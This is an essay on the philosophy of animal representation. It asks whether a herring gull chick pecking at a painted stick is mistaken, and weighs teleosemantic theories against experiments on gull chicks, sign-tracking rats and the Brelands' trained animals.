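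The chick's series is longer than the frog's, running from a thin red thing, to a parent's bill, to a parent that will regurgitate, to food. The small dark thing is itself the frog's food, so Nicholas Agar could suggest that the frog's signal represents small, dark, moving food, which includes every property that mattered. We can't combine the chick's series in this way, because the red spot isn't edible.

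Martínez shows in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* that we can't choose among the candidates by asking which one natural selection rewarded, because the detector's total benefit is the same under every description. Suppose, for example, that an ancestral chick's detector fires 100 times, 90 times at a parent's bill and 10 times at some other red thing. The chick gains 5 units of benefit from each peck at a bill and loses 1 from each peck at something else.

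| | Correct detections | False alarms | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **As a detector of bills** | 90, worth 5 each | 10, costing 1 each | 450 − 10 = 440 |
| **As a detector of red things** | 100, worth 4.4 each on average | None | 440 |

The low description makes the detector more accurate, and the high description makes each correct detection more valuable. Selection depends on the total, which doesn't change. (Martínez's full version also counts the times the detector stays off, with the same result.)

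### Can natural selection tell them apart?

Jerry Fodor turned this into an objection to teleosemantics as a whole. He supposed that, in the frog's surroundings, all flies and only flies were small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies would then be exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things. We can describe the detector's function either way, and nothing in nature favours one description. But if the content depends on which description we pick, teleosemantics hasn't explained it.

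An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the standard reply. Hearts always make a thumping noise when they pump blood, but they exist because they pump, since the thumping did nothing for survival. So we can separate two properties that always occur together if only one of them helped with survival.

This reply rules out some candidates for what the chick's signal represents. Herring gull parents have pink legs as well as red spots, but the legs didn't help make pecking useful, so the signal doesn't represent pink legs. The reply doesn't help us choose between the spot and the food, however, because chicks got food *by* detecting the spot, so both made a difference.

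Neander compared such cases to a change in antelopes' blood that increased their uptake of oxygen. This let them climb higher and reach richer pasture, which made them healthier and more likely to breed. Selection favoured the change because of the whole sequence, and there's no obvious reason to call one step its function. This problem is harder to avoid than Fodor's because it doesn't depend on the spot and the food always going together. Even if many red things brought no food, the spot and the food would both still be part of the explanation.

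### What the signal is used for

Ruth Millikan answers by looking at how the animal uses the signal. On her theory, every representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and the two have evolved or learned to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helps them only if there is danger, so the splash represents danger. It can do so even if many splashes are false alarms, as long as beavers were right often enough to benefit.

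To find what the frog's signal represents, we first identify the signal's consumer, which is the mechanism that moves the tongue. We then ask what that mechanism did for earlier frogs, which was to feed them. It could do this in the usual way only when food was in front of the frog, so the signal represents food.

The consumer of the chick's signal is a pecking mechanism, and pecking helped earlier chicks by getting them fed. Getting fed in the usual way required a parent in front of the chick with food to bring up. The signal therefore represents something like "food to be had by pecking here". When a stick prompts the signal, the signal is false, so this theory provides the error that the misidentification reading requires.

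David Papineau reaches a similar result by starting with desires. On his theory, the content of a desire is the effect that natural selection or learning favoured it for producing. The content of a belief is whatever condition would guarantee that acting on the belief satisfies the desire. If I want food and go to the fridge, I believe there is food in the fridge, because that is the condition under which going there would satisfy my desire.

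Papineau once doubted that animals without beliefs and desires had states with definite contents, but in 2016 he extended his account to them. On his account, the content of a signal in these animals depends on the job that a mechanism does without help from other mechanisms. Bergman reports that Papineau thinks the frog's tongue mechanism has the job of catching flying insects, so the signal represents a flying insect. The chick's pecking mechanism might have the job of making a parent regurgitate, while other mechanisms do the swallowing and digesting. Its signal would then represent a parent ready to regurgitate, and would also be false of a stick.

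Looking at use raises a problem because a signal helps an animal only if many other things also go right. Neander's example was the male hoverfly, which chases females. Chasing helped earlier males only when the female was fertile and no predator ate her before she could lay eggs. It seems to follow that the male's signal is false whenever he chases an infertile female. Similarly, the chick's signal would be false whenever its own parent came home with an empty stomach, which is an odd mistake to attribute to a chick that is looking straight at its parent.

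Millikan replied that a signal can represent only what its producer can pick up, and a hoverfly's eyes pick up no sign of fertility. Martínez disputes this. When the male's signal occurs, a fertile female is more likely to be nearby, because the signal singles out females and most females are fertile. Likewise, when the chick's signal occurs, a parent with food is more likely to be nearby, even if the chick can't tell a parent with food from one without. Millikan therefore needs a stricter account of what it takes to pick something up.

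Paul Pietroski's objection is closer to the chick's case. He imagined creatures called kimu, some of which inherit a mutation that makes them respond to red. They enjoy the color, and climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's internal state represents the absence of snorf and not the presence of red. Pietroski found this hard to accept, because a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would walk happily into a crowd of them to reach a red flag.

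Millikan accepts the result, because she thinks what a state represents need not be what causes it. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. But people climb hills to see sunrises, and that seems a good enough reason. The red flag example also counts against Price, because a wish to avoid snorf doesn't explain why a kimu would walk into a crowd of them.

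### What the detector responds to

On Neander's own theory, a signal from the senses represents whatever natural selection favoured the detector for *responding to*. A detector can respond only to what it is sensitive to. A frog's eyes are sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. The frog's signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and the kimu's represents red.

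The chick's signal then represents a thin, red, moving thing, or whatever the right features are, so it is true of both the stick and a parent's bill. But the link between the spot and food, which held in the nest, doesn't hold for sticks.

A shopper who sees a lit sign but finds the shop shut saw the sign correctly and wrongly concluded that the shop was open. Neander thought that people often misrepresent things without any malfunction because they make inferences like this, whereas the frog's response is presumably hard-wired. If the chick is like the frog, it sees the red thing correctly and draws no conclusion about it.

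Neander's theory still allows for mistakes. A frog with damage to a part of its brain called the thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and its signal is then false. A chick's signal would be false if something large and pale set it off. Whether the dummies used in experiments set off a false signal depends on which features selection favoured chicks for responding to. If the feature was red, a black patch that draws a peck produces a false signal. If it was any strongly contrasting patch on a thin object, the signal is true.

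The ringed rod is a harder case. Earlier chicks never met one, but it is thin, red and strongly patterned. If selection favoured those features, the rod produces a signal that is both strong and true. But if the rings attract chicks only as an accidental by-product of how the nervous system is built, which Ross-Smith could not rule out, they don't belong among those features. The dummy experiments show which features a detector responds to today, but showing which of them selection favoured takes a further argument.

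The content could also end up too low. The chick's detector responds to a bill only by responding to the light that the bill reflects, so the signal might represent a pattern of light instead of the bill. Neander answered that the detector responds to the light as a means of responding to the bill, not the other way round. Several philosophers, including Price and Marc Artiga, question whether this answer fits the rest of her theory.

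Neander's theory is better suited to explaining why a chick pecks a card bill more than a head with no bill, because there it helps to know which features set off the signal, and food is irrelevant. Millikan's is better suited to explaining why chicks peck at all, since that explanation has to mention food.

### A parent gull, and neither a red thing nor a meal

Martínez thinks it was a mistake to try to choose between high and low contents. He imagines a creature called Democritus, whose detector switches on for anything orange and round and makes him eat it. Most such things around him are peaches. The detector could evolve only because the reproduction of peach trees kept "orange and round" together with "nutritious". Martínez proposes that the detector's signal represents *peach*, the natural kind whose properties this process holds together. If an experimenter shows Democritus a cardboard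 orange, the signal it triggers is false.

The cardboard orange is very like the painted stick. Red spots stayed close to regurgitated fish because herring gulls kept reproducing, and the adults have the spots and feed their young. The chick's signal would then represent a parent gull, or perhaps its bill, which is roughly what an ordinary observer would have guessed. On this reading, the signal is false when the stick triggers it, but not when a parent that has returned without food does.

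In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga raises two problems for Martínez's method. First, it doesn't exclude the patterns of light that reach the animal's eye, because these also occurred regularly alongside the food. Second, not everything an animal can represent is a natural kind of the required sort; redness, for example, may not be.

Artiga therefore returns to Millikan's theory and adds a step. Millikan's method leaves several candidates for what a signal represents, all of them properties that helped the consumer do its job. Artiga selects the one that best explains why the others occur together. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, being a mosquito would explain why their prey was small, winged and nutritious, but having wings would not explain why it was a mosquito. On this account, toads snap at bits of cardboard because they falsely represent a fly.

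For the chick, the result is again a parent gull. Being a parent gull explains why the thing has a thin bill with a red spot, bends down to the chick's level and regurgitates when pecked, while having a red spot doesn't explain the other features.

The chick's signal may represent a parent's bill or a piece of food, rather than a parent's bill alone. Gull chicks choose food items that are red, thin or striped, so they might use one detector both for begging and for picking up food. Real dragonflies eat aphids and leafhoppers as well as mosquitoes, and Artiga accepts that their signal represents something like "a mosquito or an aphid or a leafhopper", which comes close to "a bug". A painted stick is neither a bill nor food, so the chick's signal would still be false.

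### Is there a single right answer?

Philosophers disagree about which theory of content is right and about what the right theory should imply for the frog. Bergman argues that the best explanation is that the frog's signal has no single content, and he suggests that the search for one is misguided. The signal still can't represent just anything. Nobody proposes that it represents lead pellets or distant helicopters, and each serious candidate picks out something that helped earlier frogs.

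Disagreement alone is weak evidence for this, since philosophers disagree about many questions that have answers. But the people in this debate largely agree about how the frog works and how it evolved, which makes it more plausible that they disagree about which of several real facts to call "content".

In the later paper, Bergman suggests that a signal can be partly correct, and that it is more correct the more closely the present case resembles those in which it helped the animal's ancestors. When the chick faces a stick, its signal is correct about the presence of a thin red thing but wrong about the presence of a parent and food. When the chick faces a parent with an empty stomach, the signal is wrong only about the food.

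This view conflicts with the usual assumption that a representation is either true or false. It also makes the image on the frog's retina a candidate content unless some further rule excludes it, and hardly anyone thinks that frogs represent their own retinas. Artiga adds that many states in the human brain would probably lack definite contents too, which fits poorly with cognitive science. Bergman has also dropped one of his original arguments for the view, an analogy with vague words such as "bald", because he now thinks that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon.

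The table sets out what each view implies. The entries for the chick are extrapolations from what these philosophers wrote about other animals.

| | What the frog's or toad's signal represents | What the chick's signal represents | Is it true of the stick? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Millikan** | Food | Food to be had by pecking here | No |
| **Papineau** | A flying insect | A parent ready to regurgitate | No |
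| **Neander** | Something small, dark and moving | Something thin, red and moving | Yes |
| **Martínez** | A fly | A parent gull | No |
| **Artiga** | A fly | A parent gull, or possibly a piece of food | No |
| **Bergman** | Several of these at once | Several of these at once | In some respects |

### One state that both describes and commands

All of this treats the signal as a kind of description, which can be true or false. The misidentification reading also gives the chick a goal, which is more like a command. When a person makes the corresponding mistake, we can usually separate the goal from the belief. Someone who drinks from a glass of vinegar, thinking it is water, has a sensible goal but a false belief about what the glass contains.

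Millikan proposed that simpler animals often have a single state that both represents the world and directs action. She called such states "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. For example, the length and direction of a honeybee's waggle dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, and the other bees fly accordingly. The dance represents where the nectar is and also directs the bees to go there, so they don't need to combine a belief about nectar with a separate desire for it.

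The chick's signal may also mean both "parent here" and "peck here". When the chick sees a stick, the signal is false as a description, at least on Millikan's theory, but it succeeds as a command because the chick does peck there. The chick has no separate belief that we could correct without changing its desire.

On the two readings, the chick either wants food and has a false belief about the stick, or wants red things and has a true one. If the chick has only a single state that combines belief and desire, neither description fits. It could still have a false signal, but the misidentification reading, as usually stated, would make the chick more complicated than it is.

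Whether the chick's state is of this kind is partly an empirical question. An animal with separate beliefs and desires can put the same belief to different uses. A person who knows where the water is can go there to drink, wash or put out a fire, or can avoid the place. If the chick's signal for a thin red thing leads only to pecking, whatever its other states, there is little reason to divide the signal into a belief and a desire. If an older chick can use the same information to approach a parent when hungry and ignore the parent when full, the case for separate states is better, although a command whose strength varies with hunger could have much the same effect.

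Philosophers have studied commands less than descriptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, belief-like states have dominated the debate.

### Is "mistake" just a useful word?

Frances Egan has a more radical response to the difficulty of finding a single content. In a comment on the Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, Egan objected that neither informational nor teleological theories pick out contents as precise as those we normally assume. Egan defends a pragmatist view on which they don't need to. According to Bergman, Egan thinks that researchers who attribute a content to an animal's state are using a tool to understand the animal, rather than reporting a fact that already existed.

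This would explain why people describe the chick so differently. A biologist who studies vision might find it useful to treat the signal as representing a red streak, while one who studies how chicks survive might prefer to treat it as representing a parent. Neither would be wrong, but the chick would be mistaken only under the second description.

Neander (2015) disagrees with this kind of view in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*. There are three familiar positions on content. Dualists hold that it is something beyond the physical world, eliminativists that it doesn't exist, and naturalists that it exists and science can explain it. Neander doubts that pragmatism is a real fourth option, and argues that, when pressed, it risks turning into one of the other three.

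The chick might pose a problem for pragmatism. It is useful to treat the signal as representing a parent, but not the moon. If nothing about the chick explains this difference, it is a mystery why the first description helps. If something does, such as the history of chicks and their parents, a naturalist will say that whatever explains the difference is what content is. A pragmatist could answer that the facts about the chick narrow down the useful descriptions but leave more than one. That seems right, but it brings pragmatism close to Bergman's view that the several contents are real and that people choose among them according to what they want to explain.

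### What the dispute leaves open

Experiments can't settle whether Millikan or Neander is right about the chick. They can supply facts that each theory needs, such as which features the detector responds to. But Millikan and Neander could agree about every feature that makes the chick peck, and about everything that pecking did for earlier chicks, and still disagree about whether the signal is false.

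A further difficulty is that the standard versions of teleosemantics make representation depend on a history of selection. Donald Davidson imagined a "Swampman", an exact physical copy of himself that came into existence by chance. On these versions, Swampman's brain states represent nothing, because they have no such history. A chick that came about in the same way would peck the stick exactly as a real chick does, but its signal could not be false. Many people find this implausible, and some philosophers have tried to define functions without relying on history. But if the standard versions are right, examining the chick alone could never show that it has made a mistake.

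The signal may instead represent nothing. Tyler Burge objects that teleosemantic theories find representations in plants and bacteria, where they add nothing to the ordinary biological explanation. He thinks real perception begins with constancy, the ability to respond to the same size, shape or colour despite changes in distance, angle or light. Some supporters of teleosemantics accept a requirement like this, while others think simple representations are useful enough to keep.

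Experimenters could test the chick for constancy by showing it a small spot nearby and a larger spot further away, so that both cast images of the same size on its retina. A chick that responded to the spots' real sizes would meet Burge's condition, at least for size. If it responded only to the images, we would have less reason to think that its signal represented anything in the world.

Even a false signal wouldn't establish the misidentification reading, because the chick might still have no goal. If it does have one, the goal's content raises the same problem as the signal's. Papineau's critics point out that a desire for food leads to a series of effects, from bodily movements to eating, digestion and survival, and that selection favoured the desire because of all of them. For the chick, the series would include touching the red spot, making the parent regurgitate and swallowing the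 fish. The chick's evolutionary history is compatible with a desire for any of these.

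## Could the red spot itself be what the chick wants?

If a gull chick has a goal when it pecks, the first thing that could be that goal is the red spot on its parent's bill, which the chick reaches before the parent regurgitates any food. On the cue-goal reading, the chick wants only the spot, so a stick painted with a red spot gives it what it wants.

The chick might want the red spot itself, much as people want sweetness. People probably like sweet things because sweet fruit nourished their ancestors, but someone who orders a diet cola usually isn't mistaken about the calories and gets the sweetness they wanted.

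### Signs that an animal wants a cue

When a chick pecks at a spot in front of its face, this shows only that the spot sets off pecking. We would need more evidence to suggest that the chick wants the spot.

- The chick works to get the spot. Suppose that stepping on a pad makes a red spot appear and does nothing else. A chick that learns to step on the pad isn't just reacting to the spot, because the spot isn't there yet when it steps.
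- The chick goes to the spot when it could go to food instead, and it knows where the food is.
- The chick shows no disappointment when it gets there. If it had expected food, it would presumably search the ground under the rod, or go back to begging, when no food came.

If the chick worked to get the spot, that would be evidence against the idea that it acts by reflex, but not against misidentification, because a chick that expected spots to bring food would work for them too. To rule out misidentification, we would need to see the chick choose the spot over food, or show no disappointment when it reached the spot.

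The gull experiments offer little evidence that chicks will work to get the red spot itself. The closest evidence is that Delius and Thompson's chicks walked over to red panels, but an animal can move towards a light without wanting it, as moths do.

### Two chicks that peck alike

An animal's choices depend on both what it believes and what it wants, so different combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same choices. For example, suppose the effort a chick will make to peck an object equals *pF* + *r*, where *p* is the chick's estimate of the chance that the object brings food, *F* is how much the chick values food, and *r* is how much it enjoys pecking something that looks like the object.

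Chick A cares only about food, which is worth 10 to it, but it greatly overestimates the chance that the rod will bring food. Chick B knows that the rod never brings food, but it enjoys pecking at red, patterned things. Food is worth only 4 to chick B.

| | Chick A | Chick B |
|---|---|---|
| **Parent's bill** | 0.5 × 10 + 0 = 5 | 0.5 × 4 + 3 = 5 |
| **Ringed rod** | 0.6 × 10 + 0 = 6 | 0 × 4 + 6 = 6 |
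| **Plain grey stick** | 0.1 × 10 + 0 = 1 | 0 × 4 + 1 = 1 |

Chick A is mistaken about the rod and chick B isn't, but they behave identically. Both prefer the rod to the bill by the same margin, and both would go to 6 units of trouble to reach it. An experimenter who only counts pecks at these objects, or moves them further away, can't tell the chicks apart. The same is true with other numbers, because whatever chick A believes and wants, we can give chick B a different *p* and *F* and then choose *r* so that the two still behave identically.

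Feeding both chicks might not tell them apart. If a meal halves the worth of food, chick A's effort for the rod falls from 6 to 3, while chick B's stays at 6 unless the meal also makes red things less appealing. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* describes the pull of a learned food cue as the value it has acquired multiplied by the animal's current bodily need. If hunger works like that in gulls, the meal would also halve chick B's enjoyment of the rod, and the two chicks would still match on every object.

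A better test is to change what the chicks believe. The experimenter gives both chicks plenty of experience with a grey stick that always brings food and a rod that never does, then puts the stick and the rod at opposite ends of a run and sees where each chick goes. For chick A, the stick is now worth 1 × 10 = 10 and the rod is worth nothing, so it goes to the stick. For chick B, the stick is worth 1 × 4 + 1 = 5 and the rod is still worth 6, so it goes to the rod.

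If a chick chose the rod, that would be strong evidence that it wants something about the rod itself, provided it had learned where the food was. An experimenter could check what it had learned by offering the grey stick alongside another dull stick that never brings food. If the chick chose the grey stick over the rod, we would learn less. For example, if the grey stick brought twice as much food, it would be worth 9 to chick B, which would then choose it while still liking the rod as much as before. The experimenter could measure how much food the rod's appearance is worth to a chick by increasing the food from the grey stick until the chick switched to it.

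Repeatedly presenting the rod without food might not distinguish the two chicks. Chick A should peck less as it learns that the rod brings no food, but chick B could also peck less because it gets bored. If chick A's estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.3 while chick B's enjoyment falls from 6 to 3, their pecking fades in the same way. A reflex would wane with repetition too. Resting the chicks doesn't help much, because animals often start responding again whether they had grown bored or had learned that the response brings no reward.

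Real chicks do peck less as a test goes on. In one of Ross-Smith's experiments, they pecked an average of 20.5 times in 30 seconds at the first object they saw and 14.4 times at the sixth, though they saw each object only once. Ross-Smith suggests that they were getting used to the test arena or learning that nothing in it led to food, but the peck counts would look the same in either case.

### An object at the tip of the bill

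A chick in the nest has to stop pecking at the spot when food appears, or it will never eat. To find out what might draw its pecks away, Ross-Smith tested 27 incubator-hatched chicks, aged 6 to 48 hours, that had never seen a parent. Each chick saw a card head with nothing in its bill, four heads with small shapes of equal area at the bill tip, and the ringed rod.

| Shape at the bill tip | Pecks in 30 seconds | Share of pecks at the red spot | Share of pecks at the shape |
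|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 15.4 | 64.1% | – |
| **Square** | 15.2 | 14.6% | 71.5% |
| **Stick** | 15.2 | 26.0% | 62.3% |
| **Star** | 13.9 | 32.2% | 57.7% |
| **Circle** | 16.4 | 21.0% | 55.7% |

The shapes changed where the chicks pecked but didn't significantly change how often they pecked. The rod drew 22.4 pecks, far more than any of the heads.

This result is surprising if the chick wants the red spot itself, because the spot was still there and no harder to reach. Chicks might also like pecking at small things that stick out, which could explain the result, but then their goal is no longer the spot in particular.

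The shapes didn't look much like anything a gull eats, which is a reason to doubt that the chicks took them for food. The square drew the largest share of pecks, even though it looks less like a worm or a fish than the stick does. Ross-Smith accepts that the chicks may not have been trying to feed, and suggests repeating the experiment with photographs of real food. A reflex that aims at whatever stands out most would explain the result equally well.

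Arctic terns may respond more specifically to food. Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns*, found that tern chicks pecked more at a model beak when it had a "fish" attached. From a comparison with herring gulls, they concluded that the terns are specially adapted to respond to fish-like objects on the beak. The tern chicks also pecked less at a plain red beak, which their parents have in the breeding season, than at a red beak with a black tip, which their parents have in winter. A chick's preferred target therefore need not match the bill that feeds it.

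Another of Ross-Smith's experiments is stronger evidence against the idea that chicks want redness. One of the card heads had the colours reversed, with a yellow spot on a red bill. A chick that wanted to peck something red could have pecked almost anywhere on this bill, but 73% of the pecks hit the yellow spot. On the normal head, 81% hit the red spot. The reversed head drew somewhat more pecks in total than the normal one, so redness may still have encouraged pecking, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. If these chicks wanted to peck anything in particular, it seems to have been a mark that stood out from its background.

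Chicks can also peck most at one food but be more likely to eat another. Ross-Smith gave 64 chicks a choice of six discs of chicken about the size of a bill spot, six thin strips of chicken and six pieces of earthworm. Of the chicks' first six pecks, 42% went to discs and 34% to worms, but the chicks ate 71% of the worms they pecked and only 39% of the discs. Among the 51 chicks that ate anything, the 32 that ate less pecked mostly at discs, and the 19 that ate more pecked mostly at worms.

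Ross-Smith's explanation is that the heavier eaters were hungrier. If so, chicks with little appetite still peck at things shaped like the spot, which is hard to explain if every peck is an attempt to get food. The evidence is indirect, since Ross-Smith inferred hunger from how much the chicks ate. The chicks also came from nests, where some might already have eaten worms.

### Why would a rod beat a real bill?

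The chick's preference for the supernormal rod looks like good evidence that it wants the cue itself, since it seems odd for a chick looking for its parent to prefer a rod to a parent's head.

But a chick could also prefer the rod because it mistakes the rod for a bill. Suppose bills are redder and thinner than most other things in the nest. Then the redder and thinner an object is, the less likely it is to be one of those other things, so an object redder and thinner than any real bill could seem more likely to be a bill than a real bill does. Similarly, animals that learn to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one often respond most strongly to a new stimulus that exaggerates the difference, an effect psychologists call peak shift. So it isn't absurd for chick A to rate the rod at 0.6 and the bill at 0.5.

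Ross-Smith tested which features of the rod matter by adding them one at a time to a card head and showing the resulting models to 22 chicks.

| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| **Normal head** | 10.4 |
| **Head with a thin bill** | 10.5 |
| **Head with a long bill** | 11.1 |
| **Head with a red bill and yellow spot** | 13.9 |
| **Head with three white stripes across the spot** | 17.1 |
| **Ringed rod** | 20.9 |

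The white stripes made the most difference. The gains from the four features add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's actual advantage of 10.5. When Ross-Smith instead removed one feature at a time, chicks pecked least at the model without stripes and next least at the one without red. But in that series, even the normal head drew 20.1 pecks. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing so many attractive models had made the chicks more inclined to peck at everything, so the number of pecks an object gets isn't a fixed measure of how much a chick likes it.

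Chicks also do not simply want as much of each feature as possible. They responded most strongly to rods about 3 to 4.5 mm thick, and they did not consistently prefer a red strip with stripes along its whole length to one with only three stripes.

The stripes matter to the chicks, which counts against Tinbergen and Perdeck's idea that the rod resembles a bill seen from below, since the underside of a bill has no white stripes. When Ross-Smith tested the idea, chicks pecked 16.2 times at a card model of the underside, 17.1 times at the head in profile and 21.7 times at the rod. The chicks' response to the rod also grew stronger over their first two days, whereas Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the response was useful only at the first feed. However, chicks missed the spot less often on the underside (11% of pecks) than on the profile (19%), where many of the stray pecks went to the eye, which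 suggests that the view from below does matter.

A better explanation may be that the rod resembles food. Many gulls feed their youngest chicks worms, insects and small fish, even if the adults eat other things, and these foods are often thin, with segments or scales. More than 60 chicks chose between plain food and striped or segmented food, such as plain chicken and chicken with red stripes, or smooth and ridged pasta. They pecked the striped or segmented food first in 119 of 180 trials.

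Some evidence counts against this explanation too. Ross-Smith offered 34 chicks several kinds of tinned pasta. At least 31 ate each of the hoops, loops and macaroni. Only 16 ate any of the spaghetti, even though it was probably the most like the rod, since it was 3 mm thick and came in tomato sauce. Most of the chicks that left it showed no interest in it, rather than trying and failing to swallow it.

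The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran proposed in 2004 that the preference is an accident of how the chick's visual system is wired. A system that evolved to detect bills might respond even more strongly to something chicks never met in nature. Ross-Smith's experiments weren't designed to test this, but Ross-Smith suggests doing so by comparing many gull species. If all of them responded to the rod in the same way, that would support Ramachandran, but it wouldn't be decisive, because a preference for worm-like food could also be common to many species whose chicks eat similar things.

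These accounts explain where the preference came from, but not what the chick wants now. If chicks prefer the rod because worms are good for them, a chick might mistake the rod for a worm, or it might enjoy pecking at worm-like things, as people enjoy sweetness. If the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system is wired, the chick could still enjoy pecking at the rod, or it could peck by reflex.

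Ross-Smith's results weaken one version of misidentification, that the chick mistakes the rod for a parent. Among chicks from nests, the heavier ones were probably older and knew their parents better. They pecked less at some card heads than lighter chicks did, but weight made no difference to how much chicks pecked at rods. If chicks mistook the rod for a parent, they should have lost interest in it as they learned what their parents looked like.

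### Rats that go to the signal

The best evidence that an animal can want a cue comes from rats. In a typical experiment, a lever slides out of the wall for several seconds, and then food arrives in a cup a short distance away, whatever the rat does. While the lever is out, some rats wait at the cup, which psychologists call goal-tracking. Others approach the lever and handle it, which is called sign-tracking.

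The psychologists Shelly Flagel, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge think that for sign-trackers the lever has become attractive in its own right. Their strongest evidence is that these rats will work to make the lever appear even when no food follows, while goal-trackers will not. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola, 2015) describes this finding, which comes from Robinson and Flagel. The gull experiments lack this kind of evidence.

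The two kinds of rat also differ in how they use dopamine, a chemical nerve cells use to signal one another. According to *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, sign-trackers' dopamine response shifts from the food to the cue as they learn, while goal-trackers' stays with the food, even though they also learn that the cue predicts it. Drugs that block dopamine stop rats from learning to sign-track but not from learning to goal-track. So it seems a rat can learn what a cue predicts without coming to want the cue.

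Whether an animal approaches a cue also depends on the kind of cue. Meyer, Cogan and Robinson (2014), in *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus*, used a tone as the signal instead of a lever. All the rats went to the food cup, but the tone itself was as rewarding for rats that had been sign-trackers with the lever as for those that had been goal-trackers. An animal might therefore want a cue without approaching it, especially if there is nothing to approach.

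If sign-trackers want the lever and not the food, they should keep going to the lever after the food has lost its appeal. Morrison and colleagues trained 48 rats with a lever and sugar solution, made the sugar unattractive to half of them by pairing it with illness, and then tested them without sugar. The averse rats went to the cup less than before but did not go to the lever any less. However, few of the rats were extreme sign-trackers. The researchers counted the half that used the lever most as sign-trackers, although many of these rats still favoured the cup.

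In other experiments, the result depended on how much training the rats had and how the food lost its value. Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, let rats eat their fill of the training pellets just before a test. This made no difference to sign-trackers after five training sessions, but after 17 they went to the lever less. When Keefer and colleagues instead paired the pellets with illness, a separate group of sign-trackers kept going to the lever just as much, even after 17 sessions. The full rats could respond to how they felt at the time, whereas the others had to remember that the pellets had made them ill somewhere else.

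Where the rats become ill seems to matter a great deal. In *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens Encode Different Aspects*, rats became ill four or five times after eating the food, in the same chamber where they were tested. Both sign-tracking and goal-tracking then fell sharply. A lever can therefore lose its appeal when the food does, though it often takes a stronger aversion to keep rats away from the lever than from the cup.

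Even when sign-trackers ignore a change in the food, it may not be because they want the lever. *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* describes rats that learned that a light meant food in the cup, and then that the food made them ill. The rats that later became sign-trackers kept going to the cup when the light came on. They were going to where the food would be, so a desire for the light can't easily explain this behavior. They may just be worse at using what they have learned about the food.

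A brain study fits this explanation. *Inactivation of the Basolateral Amygdala to Insular Cortex Pathway* reports that sign-tracking becomes sensitive to the food's value when experimenters shut down a connection between two brain regions. If so, sign-trackers may register that the food has lost its value but normally fail to apply this to the lever.

Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks because they mean something slightly different from ordinary wanting. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that it can occur without a conscious goal and without pleasure. A person might feel drawn to check their phone while knowing there is nothing new on it and they won't enjoy looking. If a gull chick "wants" the red spot in this sense, its response is more than a reflex, but it may not be content when it reaches the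 spot, so a lack of disappointment would be a poor test of whether the spot is what it wants.

An animal can also keep "wanting" a cue after its behavior toward the cue changes. In an omission experiment, where touching the lever cancels the food, rats change how they behave around the lever. *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors* interprets this as a change in the form of sign-tracking that leaves the lever's attraction largely intact. An experimenter who counted only touches could wrongly conclude that the rats had lost interest. Similarly, a chick that stopped pecking at a spot but stayed close to it might still want it.

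### Raccoons that wouldn't let go

Keller and Marian Breland trained more than 6,000 animals from 38 species for exhibitions and advertisements. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes their attempt to teach a raccoon to put coins in a metal box for food. The raccoon easily learned to pick up a coin, but had trouble letting go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds. When it had to deposit two coins, it rubbed them together and dipped them in the box, sometimes for minutes. This got worse over time, even though rubbing the coins brought no food, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

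Pigs did something similar with large wooden coins. At first they carried the coins quickly to a "piggy bank", but over weeks they began to drop them, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't earn enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made this worse.

The raccoon and the pigs seem to have chosen the cue over food, as we would expect if they wanted the cue itself. They had earned food many times by depositing coins, so they had every chance to learn what to do. But they handled the coins much as they handle food. Raccoons rub and dip their food, which may help them remove the shell from a crayfish, and pigs root for theirs. Breland and Breland concluded that learned behaviour drifts towards the instinctive behaviour an animal uses to get food. The coins may have triggered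 this behaviour without the animals wanting the coins.

The pigs played with the coins more when they were starving, which also counts against the idea that they wanted the coins for their own sake. A pig that enjoyed playing with coins should have put them down sooner when it was starving. Hunger may strengthen every response that belongs to feeding, or it may make food cues more attractive. Either would explain the extra play, so the pigs could be "wanting" the coins or handling them by reflex.

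A small change in a cue can matter a lot, as the Brelands found with chickens. They taught the birds to peck stationary plastic capsules off a slide for food. When the capsules began to roll down the slide, about a fifth of the chickens started dragging them into the cage and pounding them on the floor, as if breaking open a seed pod or killing an insect. Movement also affects how gull chicks respond to a cue.

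These examples are striking, but the Brelands were describing training failures, not running controlled experiments. They don't say how many raccoons behaved this way, and they didn't test whether any of the animals would work to get a coin.

The rats and the Brelands' animals had also learned that their cues led to food. A lever has no special appeal to a rat until food has followed it, so the appeal must originally come from the food, even if it later becomes partly independent. But a newly hatched gull chick pecks at a red spot before it has ever eaten. Sign-tracking shows that an animal can come to want a cue through learning, but it doesn't show that any animal wants one from hatching.

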